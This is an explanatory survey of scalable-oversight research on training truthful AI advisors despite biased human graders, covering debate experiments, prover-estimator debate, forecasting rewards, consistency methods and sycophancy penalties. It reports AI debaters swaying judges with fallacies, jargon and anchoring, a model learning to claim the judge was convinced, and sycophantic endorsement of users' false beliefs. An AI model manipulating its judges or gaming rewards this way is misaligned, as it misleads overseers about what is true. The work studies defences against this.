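In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate with judges who already disagreed about COVID-19. From 650 candidates, they chose 34 people with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A firm believer in masks might wrongly reject one of these claims, that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

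Judges first marked a claim as true or false and gave their confidence from 0 to 100. In the debate condition, two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question either one. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random, so it argued for the correct side about half the time. In both conditions, the judges then answered again. The table shows their accuracy before and after, over 448 sessions of each kind.

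| Judges | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after hearing the single adviser. For skeptical judges the gap was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A direct test of whether debate helped one group more than the other was inconclusive (p = 0.13).

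Debate also improved calibration, which is how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after the single adviser, which is worse.

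Debate moved mainstream judges' confidence 15.3 points towards the truth and skeptical judges' confidence 14.6 points. The single adviser moved skeptical judges' confidence 6.9 points towards the truth, which could be chance, and mainstream judges' confidence 12.6 points away from it. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with the adviser, compared with 8.6% of debates.

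These results provide less evidence about systematic error than the recruitment of skeptical judges suggests. Before the debates, skeptical judges were only about two points less accurate than mainstream ones, so judges' general beliefs about COVID-19 hardly predicted their mistakes on these claims. How firmly judges held a wrong answer seems to have mattered more. Debate corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33.3% of those they held with high confidence.

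The comparison also depends on how often the single adviser is right. From the published breakdown, judges gave the correct answer in about 84% of sessions with a correct adviser and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. If they reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right a fraction a of the time, their accuracy would be

0.84a + 0.37(1 − a)

which reaches debate's 70% when a is about 0.7. A judge who always accepted the answers of an adviser with 75% accuracy would do better still. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier study in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result, as one would expect if the design makes advisers argue for wrong answers half the time. The low baseline has a purpose, since a developer who needs oversight can't assume that the adviser is trying to be right. But it does not show that debate beats the advisers people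 already use.

### When the judges start out wrong

A newer experiment comes closer to testing a shared misconception. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten developments in science and technology that many people know little about. They first asked each participant a general question, such as whether anyone has built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then asked a more specific question whose answer was likely to be influenced by that general belief, such as whether American policy in the 1970s banned supersonic passenger flights or only funded research and gave up.

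Participants then either read a debate about the specific question between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one answer. The table separates judges by whether their general belief was true or false.

| General belief | Debate (92 judges) | Single adviser (80 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| True | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| False | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
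| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

The overall improvement after debate was significant (p = 0.028). Judges with a false general belief gained the most, but there were only 45 of them, and their gain was not significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

Debate reduced the systematic error but didn't remove it. Judges who started with the false belief still chose the wrong answer in about 56% of debates. If every judge had shared that belief, the false side would have won most debates, and training would have rewarded it. The true side won most debates overall because half the judges already held the true belief. Based on the two groups' accuracy, it would lose its majority once about 78% of judges held the false belief.

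The comparison with the single adviser is weaker than it looks. Judges finished nine points higher after debate, but chance could easily produce that difference in groups of this size, and the debate group had started ten points lower. Worryingly, the adviser raised judges' confidence from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell slightly.

Several extensions produced no clear benefit. When another group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which was not significantly better than guessing. Discussing the debate in small groups left accuracy almost unchanged (63.0% before, 62.2% after). When the separate verdicts of three judges were combined by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but voting did not solve the problem for groups in which most members had the false belief, which were right only 41.7% of the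 time.

### Hidden texts and rhetorical tricks

Earlier studies disagree about whether debate helps. Carro and colleagues report in their review that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about stories. Longer debates worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, as in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Rahman and colleagues report that human judges reached up to 88% accuracy in that setting. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold, which would mean that the strongest results come from the easier problem of supplying information.

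Debaters may also win through style. Liu and colleagues used language models to write 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the true culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, one side was made to use logical fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring, which relies on people's tendency to stick to the first thing they hear. Each of 369 people judged one debate and could earn a small bonus by naming the culprit.

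The techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not it was right. If the true side normally wins 54% of debates, a shift of this size towards the false side would let the false side win most of them. The study did not establish an effect for any of the four techniques separately. Liu and colleagues also kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average attempt might have less effect. Debaters trained against each other might both learn such tricks, which could then cancel out, but the study only included debates in which one side used them.

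Only about 30% of judges correctly identified the side that had used manipulation, and they chose that side less often than the other judges did (48%, compared with 63%). Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first but only 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But each story kept the same order in every version, so the comparison is between two different pairs of stories, and the pair in which the true side spoke second may have been harder.

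Developers who train with debate may prefer AI judges because people are slow and expensive. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model that argued without an opponent learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced. Adding an opponent and a final rebuttal made accuracy with a deliberately weakened judge almost as high as with a stronger judge and no rebuttal. But a weak judge is not necessarily biased. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold false general beliefs, debate reduced its correct verdicts from 13.1% to 8.1%. Under similar instructions, debate increased Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts from 3.5% to 20.2%.

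### Letting one debater overwrite the judge

The experiments test ways to make judges more accurate. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) instead accepts that people will be wrong about some things and asks for arguments that would hold despite those errors.

*Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) describes recursive debate, in which the debaters split a complex problem into simpler subproblems. These form a tree, with the main claim at the top and small questions for people to answer at the ends of the branches. Asking people every question would be impractical, so the debate has to settle the claim while skipping most of them. Random mistakes in the answers may average out, but a false claim can succeed if it depends on questions that people consistently get wrong.

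Irving assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. The questions come from some probability distribution μ, which specifies how often each kind of question occurs. One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that the claim is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob gets an extra power, which works as follows:

1. Bob chooses a rule R that marks some questions, with R(x) = 1 for a marked question x and 0 for any other.
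2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of the distribution, so that Pr(R(x) = 1) ≤ ε when x comes from μ.
3. Whenever the debate uses a person's answer to a marked question, Bob may replace it with any answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on human errors. By assumption, those errors fit within the fraction ε, so Bob can defeat the claim by marking exactly those questions and supplying the correct answers. Alice can therefore win only with an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. Irving adds that such an argument is also enough for her to win if both debaters have unlimited computing power.

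For example, with 1,000 equally likely judgments and an ε of 1%, Bob may overwrite 10. If a claim rests on a single judgment, such as what a clause in a contract means, Bob can defeat it by overwriting that judgment, even if the person had read the clause correctly. Another claim has the support of 30 independent judgments and needs a majority of them to be accepted. Bob can turn 10 against it, but it survives because the other 20 still support it.

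The 30 judgments have to be alternatives to one another. If they were steps in a proof that needed all of them, overwriting one would be enough. If all 30 relied on one earlier judgment, such as whether a database is reliable, overwriting that judgment would also be enough.

The required support grows quickly with ε. If Bob can overwrite k judgments, a claim needs at least 2k + 1 judgments in its favor to win by majority, assuming none are against it.

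| ε | Judgments Bob may overwrite, out of 1,000 | Supporting judgments the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 21 |
| 5% | 50 | 101 |
| 30% | 300 | 601 |

The last row corresponds to the error rate of Rahman and colleagues' judges after debate. Few claims could meet that requirement, so the protocol depends on splitting problems into questions that people almost always answer correctly. It also rejects true claims that have only a little support, however good it is.

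Setting ε too low creates the opposite problem, because Bob may be unable to correct enough errors to defeat a false claim. Suppose ε is 1%, which lets him correct 10 of 1,000 judgments, but people are wrong on 20. If all 20 errors are among 30 judgments that appear to support a false claim, Bob can correct only 10 of them, and the claim wins by 20 to 10.

In practice, Bob's rule has to cover far more questions than anyone could list. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters see the main question. Cliff makes each human judgment the debate needs, starting from the saved state every time so that earlier decisions cannot influence later ones. Developers can check the limit by showing Cliff random questions from μ. Out of 2,000, Cliff should mark about 20 if the rate is 1% and about 40 if it is 2%, a difference large enough to detect. But Cliff would need to have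 worked out a good strategy in advance, which Irving says could be very hard. He also notes that debaters with realistic computing limits could mark only errors they can describe efficiently.

### Which questions count

The biggest difficulty is choosing μ. It could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people normally receive, or the distribution of questions that trained debaters ask. Irving points out that the two could differ greatly, because debaters may concentrate on strange questions that are rare elsewhere.

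Suppose people answer a million ordinary questions and get 1% of them, or 10,000, wrong. A dishonest debater, Alice, steers a debate so that all 1,000 questions people judge in it are among those 10,000. People are then wrong every time, although their error rate on ordinary questions is still 1%.

If ε applies to the million ordinary questions, Bob may overwrite all 1,000 judgments, since they are only 0.1% of the total. This lets him defeat Alice's false claim, but he could defeat a true claim about the same subject just as easily. If ε applies to the questions in the debate, Bob can overwrite only 10 of them, and the false claim stands.

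Developers may not know the natural distribution of questions, but they can observe which questions trained debaters ask and could test people on those. Irving cautions that a low error rate remains an assumption in either case. The questions may also change as the debaters improve, so a measurement from early in training could soon be out of date.

The commenter Roger Dearnaley adds that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or under someone's influence, and that manipulation can push their errors in a predictable direction. Liu and colleagues' results support this, because the same evidence led to different verdicts depending on how one side presented it. A debater might therefore create new errors as well as find existing ones, and an error rate measured without persuasive debaters would be too low.

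### Setting ε without knowing the answers

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many important questions have no known answers to compare with people's judgments.

Irving suggests that developers can sometimes get more accurate answers by spending more, for instance on larger teams of experts who take longer. They could then estimate how often the ordinary answers were wrong, provided they know μ, which he says is hard. If experts rechecked 300 randomly chosen judgments and found no errors, developers could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce that result only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). However, the experts might share the graders' misconceptions, which the check would not detect.

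The second option is to raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, such as AI safety research, and then lower it slightly. Irving concedes that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful work, but people's actual error rate could be higher. If useful work stops at an ε of 2% and people are wrong 4% of the time, the chosen ε will be too small to guarantee anything.

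### An oracle that is never wrong

Wei Dai also asks which questions have arguments robust enough to win, and offers an analogy that suggests there may be few such questions. The analogy replaces the human judges with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that always correctly determines whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can determine this for every case.

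Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program, T, stops. The oracle could settle this, but Bob may overwrite its answers on a fraction ε of all programs. The programs relevant to T are a tiny part of the total, so Bob can overwrite the answers for all of them. Alice then loses even when she is right, unless she can prove the answer without the oracle.

The same could happen with human judgments. If μ covers a million medical questions, an ε of 1% lets Bob overwrite 10,000 answers. Perhaps only 200 of the million bear on whether a certain drug damages the kidneys. Bob could overwrite all 200, so Alice couldn't win even if everyone who understands the drug agreed.

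Wei Dai assumes in his objection that Bob chooses what to overwrite after seeing the main question, and asks whether this is right. The assumption holds in the version with Cliff, since the debaters see the question before the copy is saved. Wei Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving discusses only how to set ε in his reply. One possible answer is to measure ε on the questions in the debate itself. If the drug debate used all 200 judgments equally often, Bob could overwrite only two, and a well-supported claim would survive. But developers would then have to know that people are right 99% of the time on the questions the debaters chose, and those are the questions where a dishonest debater has most reason to look for mistakes.

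## Rewarding forecasts, consistency and coverage instead of approval

Assistance and debate aim to make people better judges, but the reward still depends on what they conclude. For some questions, developers can reward something other than approval. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* tested three such rewards. One scored forecasts against later events, another favored answers consistent with the model's other answers, and the third counted how many considerations from a human answer the model also raised. People still choose the questions and write the human answers, but no grader has to decide whether the model is right.

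### Why an honest forecast scores best

The Brier score, which Rahman and colleagues used to measure their judges' calibration, penalizes a stated probability q for its distance from the outcome y (1 or 0):

Brier score = (q − y)²

If the event really has probability p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p(1 − p) term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no forecaster can remove it. The (q − p)² term is the added penalty for reporting anything other than p. For an event with a probability of 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9 and 0.30 for reporting 1. Statisticians call a score like this strictly proper, because the average penalty is lowest only when the forecaster reports the true probability.

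Other reasonable-looking scores can favor false certainty over an honest forecast. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, and a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance of happening. By that estimate, forecasting 0.7 brings an average penalty of 0.42, while forecasting 1 brings only 0.30. Approval can have the same flaw, since graders in Hosking and colleagues' experiment gave cautious answers the lowest overall scores.

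Outcomes are noisy too. An honest 70% forecast looks wrong 30% of the time, and a reckless one sometimes looks right. This random error shrinks over many questions, unlike the error from a misconception that graders share. Even so, the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalizes it.

### What training on outcomes achieved

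In the truth-seeking study, training on Brier scores improved forecasts more than imitating example forecasts or putting examples in the prompt. It improved both calibration and the model's ability to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, while imitation made calibration worse.

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, and about 100,000 computer-generated ones. Each question came with news headlines from before its forecast date. The model saw each question only once, in chronological order, because on a second pass it would already have learned the outcome. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

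| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training (seven forecasts combined) | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the small model and the market, and the trained model beat o1, which was probably at least ten times larger. Part of the gain may come from combining seven forecasts, which was not done for o1.

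Turtel and colleagues gave their model its evidence, but *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a larger model to find its own by searching a news archive that contained only articles published by the forecast date. The model forecast each event on several dates and was scored on every forecast during training. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on one benchmark and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. Giving every outcome the same probability would score 0.771 on the first and 0.680 on the second. These scores add up the errors over several possible outcomes, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.

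Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's avoidable error into an information gap, caused by evidence it did not find, and a reporting gap, caused by misjudging the evidence it did find. They gave one model the evidence another had collected and found that training had narrowed both gaps. This is encouraging because looking for evidence is a large part of truth-seeking.

### How training can spoil a proper score

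A proper score rewards honesty only if the training method preserves that incentive. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model answer each question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from that average by the spread of scores in the group.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7 and the model tries forecasts of 0.68 and 0.72. If the event happens, the higher forecast scores better by 0.024. If it doesn't, the higher forecast scores worse by 0.056. On average these differences cancel out (0.7 × 0.024 = 0.3 × 0.056), so training doesn't push the forecast away from 0.7. Dividing the scores by their spread makes the two differences the same size. The higher forecast then scores better 70% of the time and worse by the same amount 30% of the time, so training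 pushes the forecast up. The same happens at 0.8 and 0.9, so the forecast drifts towards certainty.

Turtel and colleagues saw this drift with standard GRPO, where 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division the share was 7.9%, although some answers then became gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats such extreme forecasts as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly. Ye and colleagues show that with more than two outcomes the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome rated most likely was correct, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

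On open-ended questions, where the model has to name an answer and state its confidence, training only on Brier scores can discourage guessing. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that a model trained this way answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct guess at low confidence added very little reward. Adding a separate reward for correct answers cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4% and improved accuracy.

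### Changes of mind that should be unpredictable

Outcomes show whether an advisor was right, but not whether it weighed the evidence fairly. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for confirmation bias that works without knowing the correct answers. If an advisor is 70% confident and expects more thought to leave it at 75%, it should already be at 75%. A rational reasoner's changes in confidence therefore average zero, whatever its starting confidence.

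The test fits a straight line to many such changes:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

A positive M means beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean. For example, if an advisor that starts at 70% ends at 75% on average, and one that starts at 30% ends at 25%, M is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25.

He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasts, on decisions about academic papers, and on opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to dispute their views. Another model read the reasoning and estimated the belief expressed at each step. When the models reasoned alone, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. M averaged 0.037 per step for forecasts, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the overall average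 (0.072, compared with 0.075 without instructions). When two copies of a model debated a forecast, none of the 18 combinations showed a significant bias in either direction.

A positive M could be harmless if a model's initial estimates are underconfident. If it assigns 60% to events that happen 80% of the time, further reasoning should raise its confidence. But on forecasting questions, the combinations with M further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which suggests that the changes in confidence were mostly unjustified. He and colleagues say they did not demonstrate this link for the paper decisions, and the Reddit opinions have no outcomes to check.

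Nobody appears to have trained a model to lower M, though He and colleagues suggest it. Used alone, the score would reward an advisor that never updates its beliefs, since such an advisor scores zero. A Brier reward would penalize this on forecasting questions, but nothing would penalize it on moral questions.

### Labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, replaced graders' labels with labels that a model generated itself. (Jiaxin Wen also led the experiments on RLHF and misleading answers.) The method gives each set of true-or-false labels a score:

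U = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

Mutual predictability measures how confidently the model can predict each label after seeing all the others. It is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to those labels, and α sets its weight in U. Contradictions include marking two different answers to the same math problem as correct. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs contradictions. It usually keeps a change only if U rises.

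Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models trained on outside labels. The outside labels were the correct answers for the first two tasks in the table and came from crowd workers for the third.

| Task | Accuracy with the model's own labels | Accuracy with outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Checking math solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% |
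| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% |

They also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet this way. On average, it matched an assistant trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on math and coding.

These results show that a model can contain knowledge that its graders' labels don't elicit. They are weaker evidence about grader bias, because the standard for the third task was the majority vote of four people, and another reward model scored the assistants. A bias shared by most graders would count as correct under the majority vote and might also count as correct under the reward model.

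The method also works only for concepts that are already salient in the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than chance. That limitation is reasonable for an arbitrary preference, but a true idea that hardly anyone has written about might be just as hard for the method to find.

### How a consistent set of beliefs can be false

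Consider three statements, all of them false:

- Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons.
- Earth is closest to the sun in July.
- Australia has its summer in July.

A reward for consistency can show that a model has made a mistake, but not which belief it should give up. Suppose three claims are all false, and the first two imply the third. Marking all three false is consistent, but so is marking all three true. If a model accepts the first two and rejects the third, changing any one label removes the contradiction, but none of those changes gets all three right.

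Mutual predictability has to break the tie, and it depends on the text the model learned from. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical defense of this reliance. It describes Wen and colleagues' method, debate and similar techniques as ways of finding the answers that are jointly most probable according to the original model, and argues that no better starting assumption is available in practice. This is a reason to expect good results on average, but not in every case. The method would not have corrected a chatbot trained on church text in 1543, because its mistaken beliefs about the heavens fitted together well.

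Consistent labels can also track something other than truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked models which political statements were accurate, using statements that fact-checkers had rated. Most of the label-free methods they tested sorted the statements by political leaning instead. Performance also fell on math problems when the prompt said a character agreed with one of the solutions, which is a simple form of sycophancy. Another test mixed math with statements of political values, where a good method would be confident about the math and noncommittal about the values. No method did reliably well. They tested a method that is related to Wen and colleagues' but needs less compute, and earlier work had found that the two produce labels of similar accuracy.

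The truth-seeking study used a similar shortcut for free-form answers. The model answered a set of questions, then repeatedly rewrote each answer with all its other answers in view. This reduced over-optimizing for acceptability, the study's term for avoiding offense at the expense of following the evidence.

The study also found that models with more mutually predictable answers ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, and treated that ranking as a gold standard. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the public votes behind it favor agreement with the user. The correlation therefore shows that consistency goes with approval, not necessarily with truth. The study's results on model size bear more directly on grader bias. When it measured consistency using models that had only learned to predict text, larger ones tracked the ranking better, but among models trained to follow instructions, larger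 ones tracked it worse. The researchers suspect that training on preferences devotes the extra capacity to style.

### Credit for considerations

Many conceptual questions have no outcome or reliable answer to check against, only human answers of mixed quality. Training a model to imitate those answers teaches it their mistakes and discourages it from thinking of points the writers missed. The study's coverage reward avoids this by listing the considerations in a human answer and scoring the model by the share it mentions.

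Suppose a person writes an answer opposing a higher minimum wage and makes five points, about jobs, prices, poverty, automation and regional differences. A model that makes four of those points and adds two others scores 80% whether it supports or opposes the increase, so a grader who disliked its conclusion could not lower its score.

The researchers trained on questions from r/ChangeMyView, old books and highly cited recent papers. They report very large improvements, including on subjects and measures outside the training, and attribute them to the model's new ability to use much longer reasoning. The model also began to organize its answers as forecasting reports with numerical probabilities, although the training did not require this. It became better at thinking of things to consider, but its judgment did not obviously improve.

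The reward doesn't penalize bad points, so a model that lists fifty considerations could earn full marks even if forty of them are irrelevant or false. Human bias can also enter through the list of considerations used for grading. If every available answer about the minimum wage comes from economists who ignore regional differences, a model earns nothing for mentioning those differences.

### Little transfer from one skill to another

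Training on one measure mostly didn't improve the others, as it should have if these rewards taught a general habit of truth-seeking. When the researchers trained on one measure and tested on another, the training was useless or harmful about half the time. Only two combinations transferred substantially, each within a single subject. Consistency training on conceptual questions made models better at clearing up conceptual confusion, and training on forecasting outcomes made their forecasts more consistent. Training on Brier scores also somewhat reduced over-optimizing for acceptability.

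The study found no correlation between accuracy at forecasting and accuracy at judging academic papers across different instructions to the models. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because the average forecasting score ranged only from 0.215 to 0.235, and a correlation is hard to detect with so little variation.

Rewarding coverage improves brainstorming, and rewarding Brier scores improves turning considerations into a judgment. The two rewards looked complementary, but training on coverage first and Brier scores second worked poorly. The researchers advise choosing one according to the advisor's purpose. They don't report trying the opposite order or both rewards at once, so the two may be compatible under a different procedure. They describe the study as a first step that shouldn't be seen as conclusive.

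Clymer's proposal works only if good habits learned on neutral questions, such as the effects of student loans, carry over to contested ones. These experiments did not test his approach of having people grade the reasoning process, but they give little reason to expect the habits to carry over automatically.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Another family of methods has people predict one another's answers. Suppose researchers ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 65% say yes, so a majority vote gives the wrong answer. The researchers also ask what share of people will say yes, and the average prediction is 75%. People who think the capital is Philadelphia expect most others to agree, and people who know it is Harrisburg also expect many to say yes, because they know the mistake is common. "No" therefore gets 35% of the answers when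 people expected 25%, which makes it surprisingly popular.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, turns this into a payment. Part of each person's score is

ln(actual share giving that answer / predicted share)

Here "no" scores ln(0.35/0.25), or +0.34, and "yes" scores ln(0.65/0.75), or −0.14. The rest of the score rewards accurate predictions of how others will answer. The people running the survey can calculate the score without knowing the capital.

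The method depends on an informed minority that understands the majority's mistake, so it can't find a truth that nobody knows. It can also select a deluded minority's answer. If 2% of people believe the Earth is flat and people predict, on average, that 1% do, then "flat" counts as surprisingly popular.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the truth serum as a training reward. After a user stated an opinion, a 3-billion-parameter model answered each true-or-false question 64 times. With each answer, it predicted what percentage of people would say "true", and the 64 responses served as the survey. After training, the user's opinion changed the model's answer on 4% of questions, down from 23%. Accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

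The evidence is limited. The test had 100 questions, and each version of the model was trained only once. On the same kind of test, three of the four other models showed no significant improvement, although one of them had little sycophancy to remove. Ordinary training on correct answers worked slightly better and needed about one-eightieth of the computing power. Rewarding only good predictions, regardless of the answers, reduced sycophancy nearly as much, and the theory doesn't explain why.

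Mytsyk and colleagues also point out that the reward pushes a model towards what it believes without the user's influence, and that belief may be false. An advisor that sincerely believes the distance story would still tell it to every user.

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) reward an answer for helping a small model predict what other models will say. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can also anticipate the mistakes others will make. The small model can be far weaker than the ones it scores. A model with 135 million parameters provided a reward that restored most of the truthfulness an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through deliberately harmful training. AI judges that directly assessed deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size did worse than guessing.

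Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers relate, or that the pool is large and varied enough for their differences to average out. As with the truth serum, the guarantee covers whether models report their beliefs honestly, not whether those beliefs are true.

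### Questions with no outcome to score

Outcomes offer the firmest protection against grader bias, but many of the questions people bring to advisors don't have one.

| Question | Why no outcome can score the answer |
|---|---|
| Would higher pay justify the jobs a $15 minimum wage might cost? | The answer depends on values as well as events |
| Would I have recovered faster on the other drug? | The patient took only one of them |
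| Is this AI system safe to release? | The evidence arrives after the decision, if at all |
| Is this argument about consciousness sound? | No future event would settle it |

For some questions, developers can score part of an advisor's answer by comparing its forecasts with what happens. The advisor could forecast employment in states that are about to raise their minimum wage, or the result of a drug trial before its publication. Someone still has to judge how the advisor gets from those forecasts to its advice, and bias could enter at that step.

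Following advice can also make it impossible to check. If an advisor warns against releasing an AI system and the developer holds it back, nobody learns whether the warning was correct. Only advice to go ahead gets scored, so the scores would reveal reckless approvals but not needless warnings.

He and colleagues found the strongest confirmation bias in the Reddit opinions, many of which concern values. Developers can't score answers to questions about values against outcomes, so they still depend on people's judgments for those questions.

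## Estimating grader error and correcting for it

Rewards that don't depend on human approval cover only some questions, so developers will keep training advisors on human judgments. If developers can estimate how those judgments are wrong, they may be able to correct the errors and keep the rest of what advisors learn from graders.

### A penalty for agreeing with a false belief

Shapira and colleagues, who worked out how a reward gap makes an advisor more sycophantic, also derived a correction. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief that the user has expressed. They looked for the smallest change that would stop training from making endorsement more common than it was in the starting model. Among all advisors that meet this condition, exactly one is closest to the ordinary RLHF result in KL divergence, and training produces it if

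λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀)

Here β is the optimization pressure, m₁ is the average of exp(β·r) over the starting model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces endorsement, so λ is zero.

In the earlier example, graders prefer an endorsement of the distance story 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.20. If every endorsement scores 0.20 more than every correction, m₁/m₀ is exp(0.20β), so λ is 0.20 at any β. Without the penalty, endorsement rises from 30% to 54% at β = 5. With the penalty, endorsements and corrections score the same, so endorsement stays at 30%.

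The advisor therefore remains as sycophantic as the starting model. A developer who wants less sycophancy can use a larger penalty, but this moves the advisor further from the ordinary RLHF result. In this example, a λ of 0.60 at β = 5 would cut endorsement to about 5%.

The calculation is more complicated when scores vary. Suppose all corrections score 0, nine-tenths of endorsements also score 0, and the other tenth, which are unusually charming, score 2. The average gap is still 0.20, but keeping endorsement at 30% now requires a λ of 0.49 at β = 1 and 1.54 at β = 5. At β = 5, nearly all the remaining endorsements are the charming ones.

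Calculating a separate λ for every question would take too much computing power and might not carry over to new questions. Shapira and colleagues therefore suggest a single λ that holds the average rate of endorsement steady. Suppose half the questions have a gap of 0.40, half have none, and endorsement starts at 30% on both. At β = 5, a λ of about 0.24 keeps the average at 30%, but endorsement rises to 49% on the first half and falls to 11% on the second.

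### Knowing which beliefs are false

The penalty applies only to false beliefs, so someone has to decide which users are wrong. A developer who believes that the Earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons would classify a user who credits the Earth's tilt as mistaken, and would then penalize answers that tell this user the truth. Penalizing all agreement avoids this decision, but it discourages the advisor from confirming what users get right.

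The developer also needs a program that detects endorsement, which is often implicit. Shapira and colleagues warn that neutrality can be hard to distinguish from soft endorsement, and that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. If the detector misses one endorsement in ten, perhaps those that only hint at agreement, the missed endorsements keep their advantage. With the uniform gap of 0.20 and a λ of 0.20, total endorsement then rises from 30% to only 33% at β = 5, but to 73% at β = 20.

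Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point to an earlier experiment, in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024), that built the detector from the reward model itself. Papadatos and Freedman used about 400 examples to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognize sycophantic answers. They then subtracted a multiple of the probe's score from the reward.

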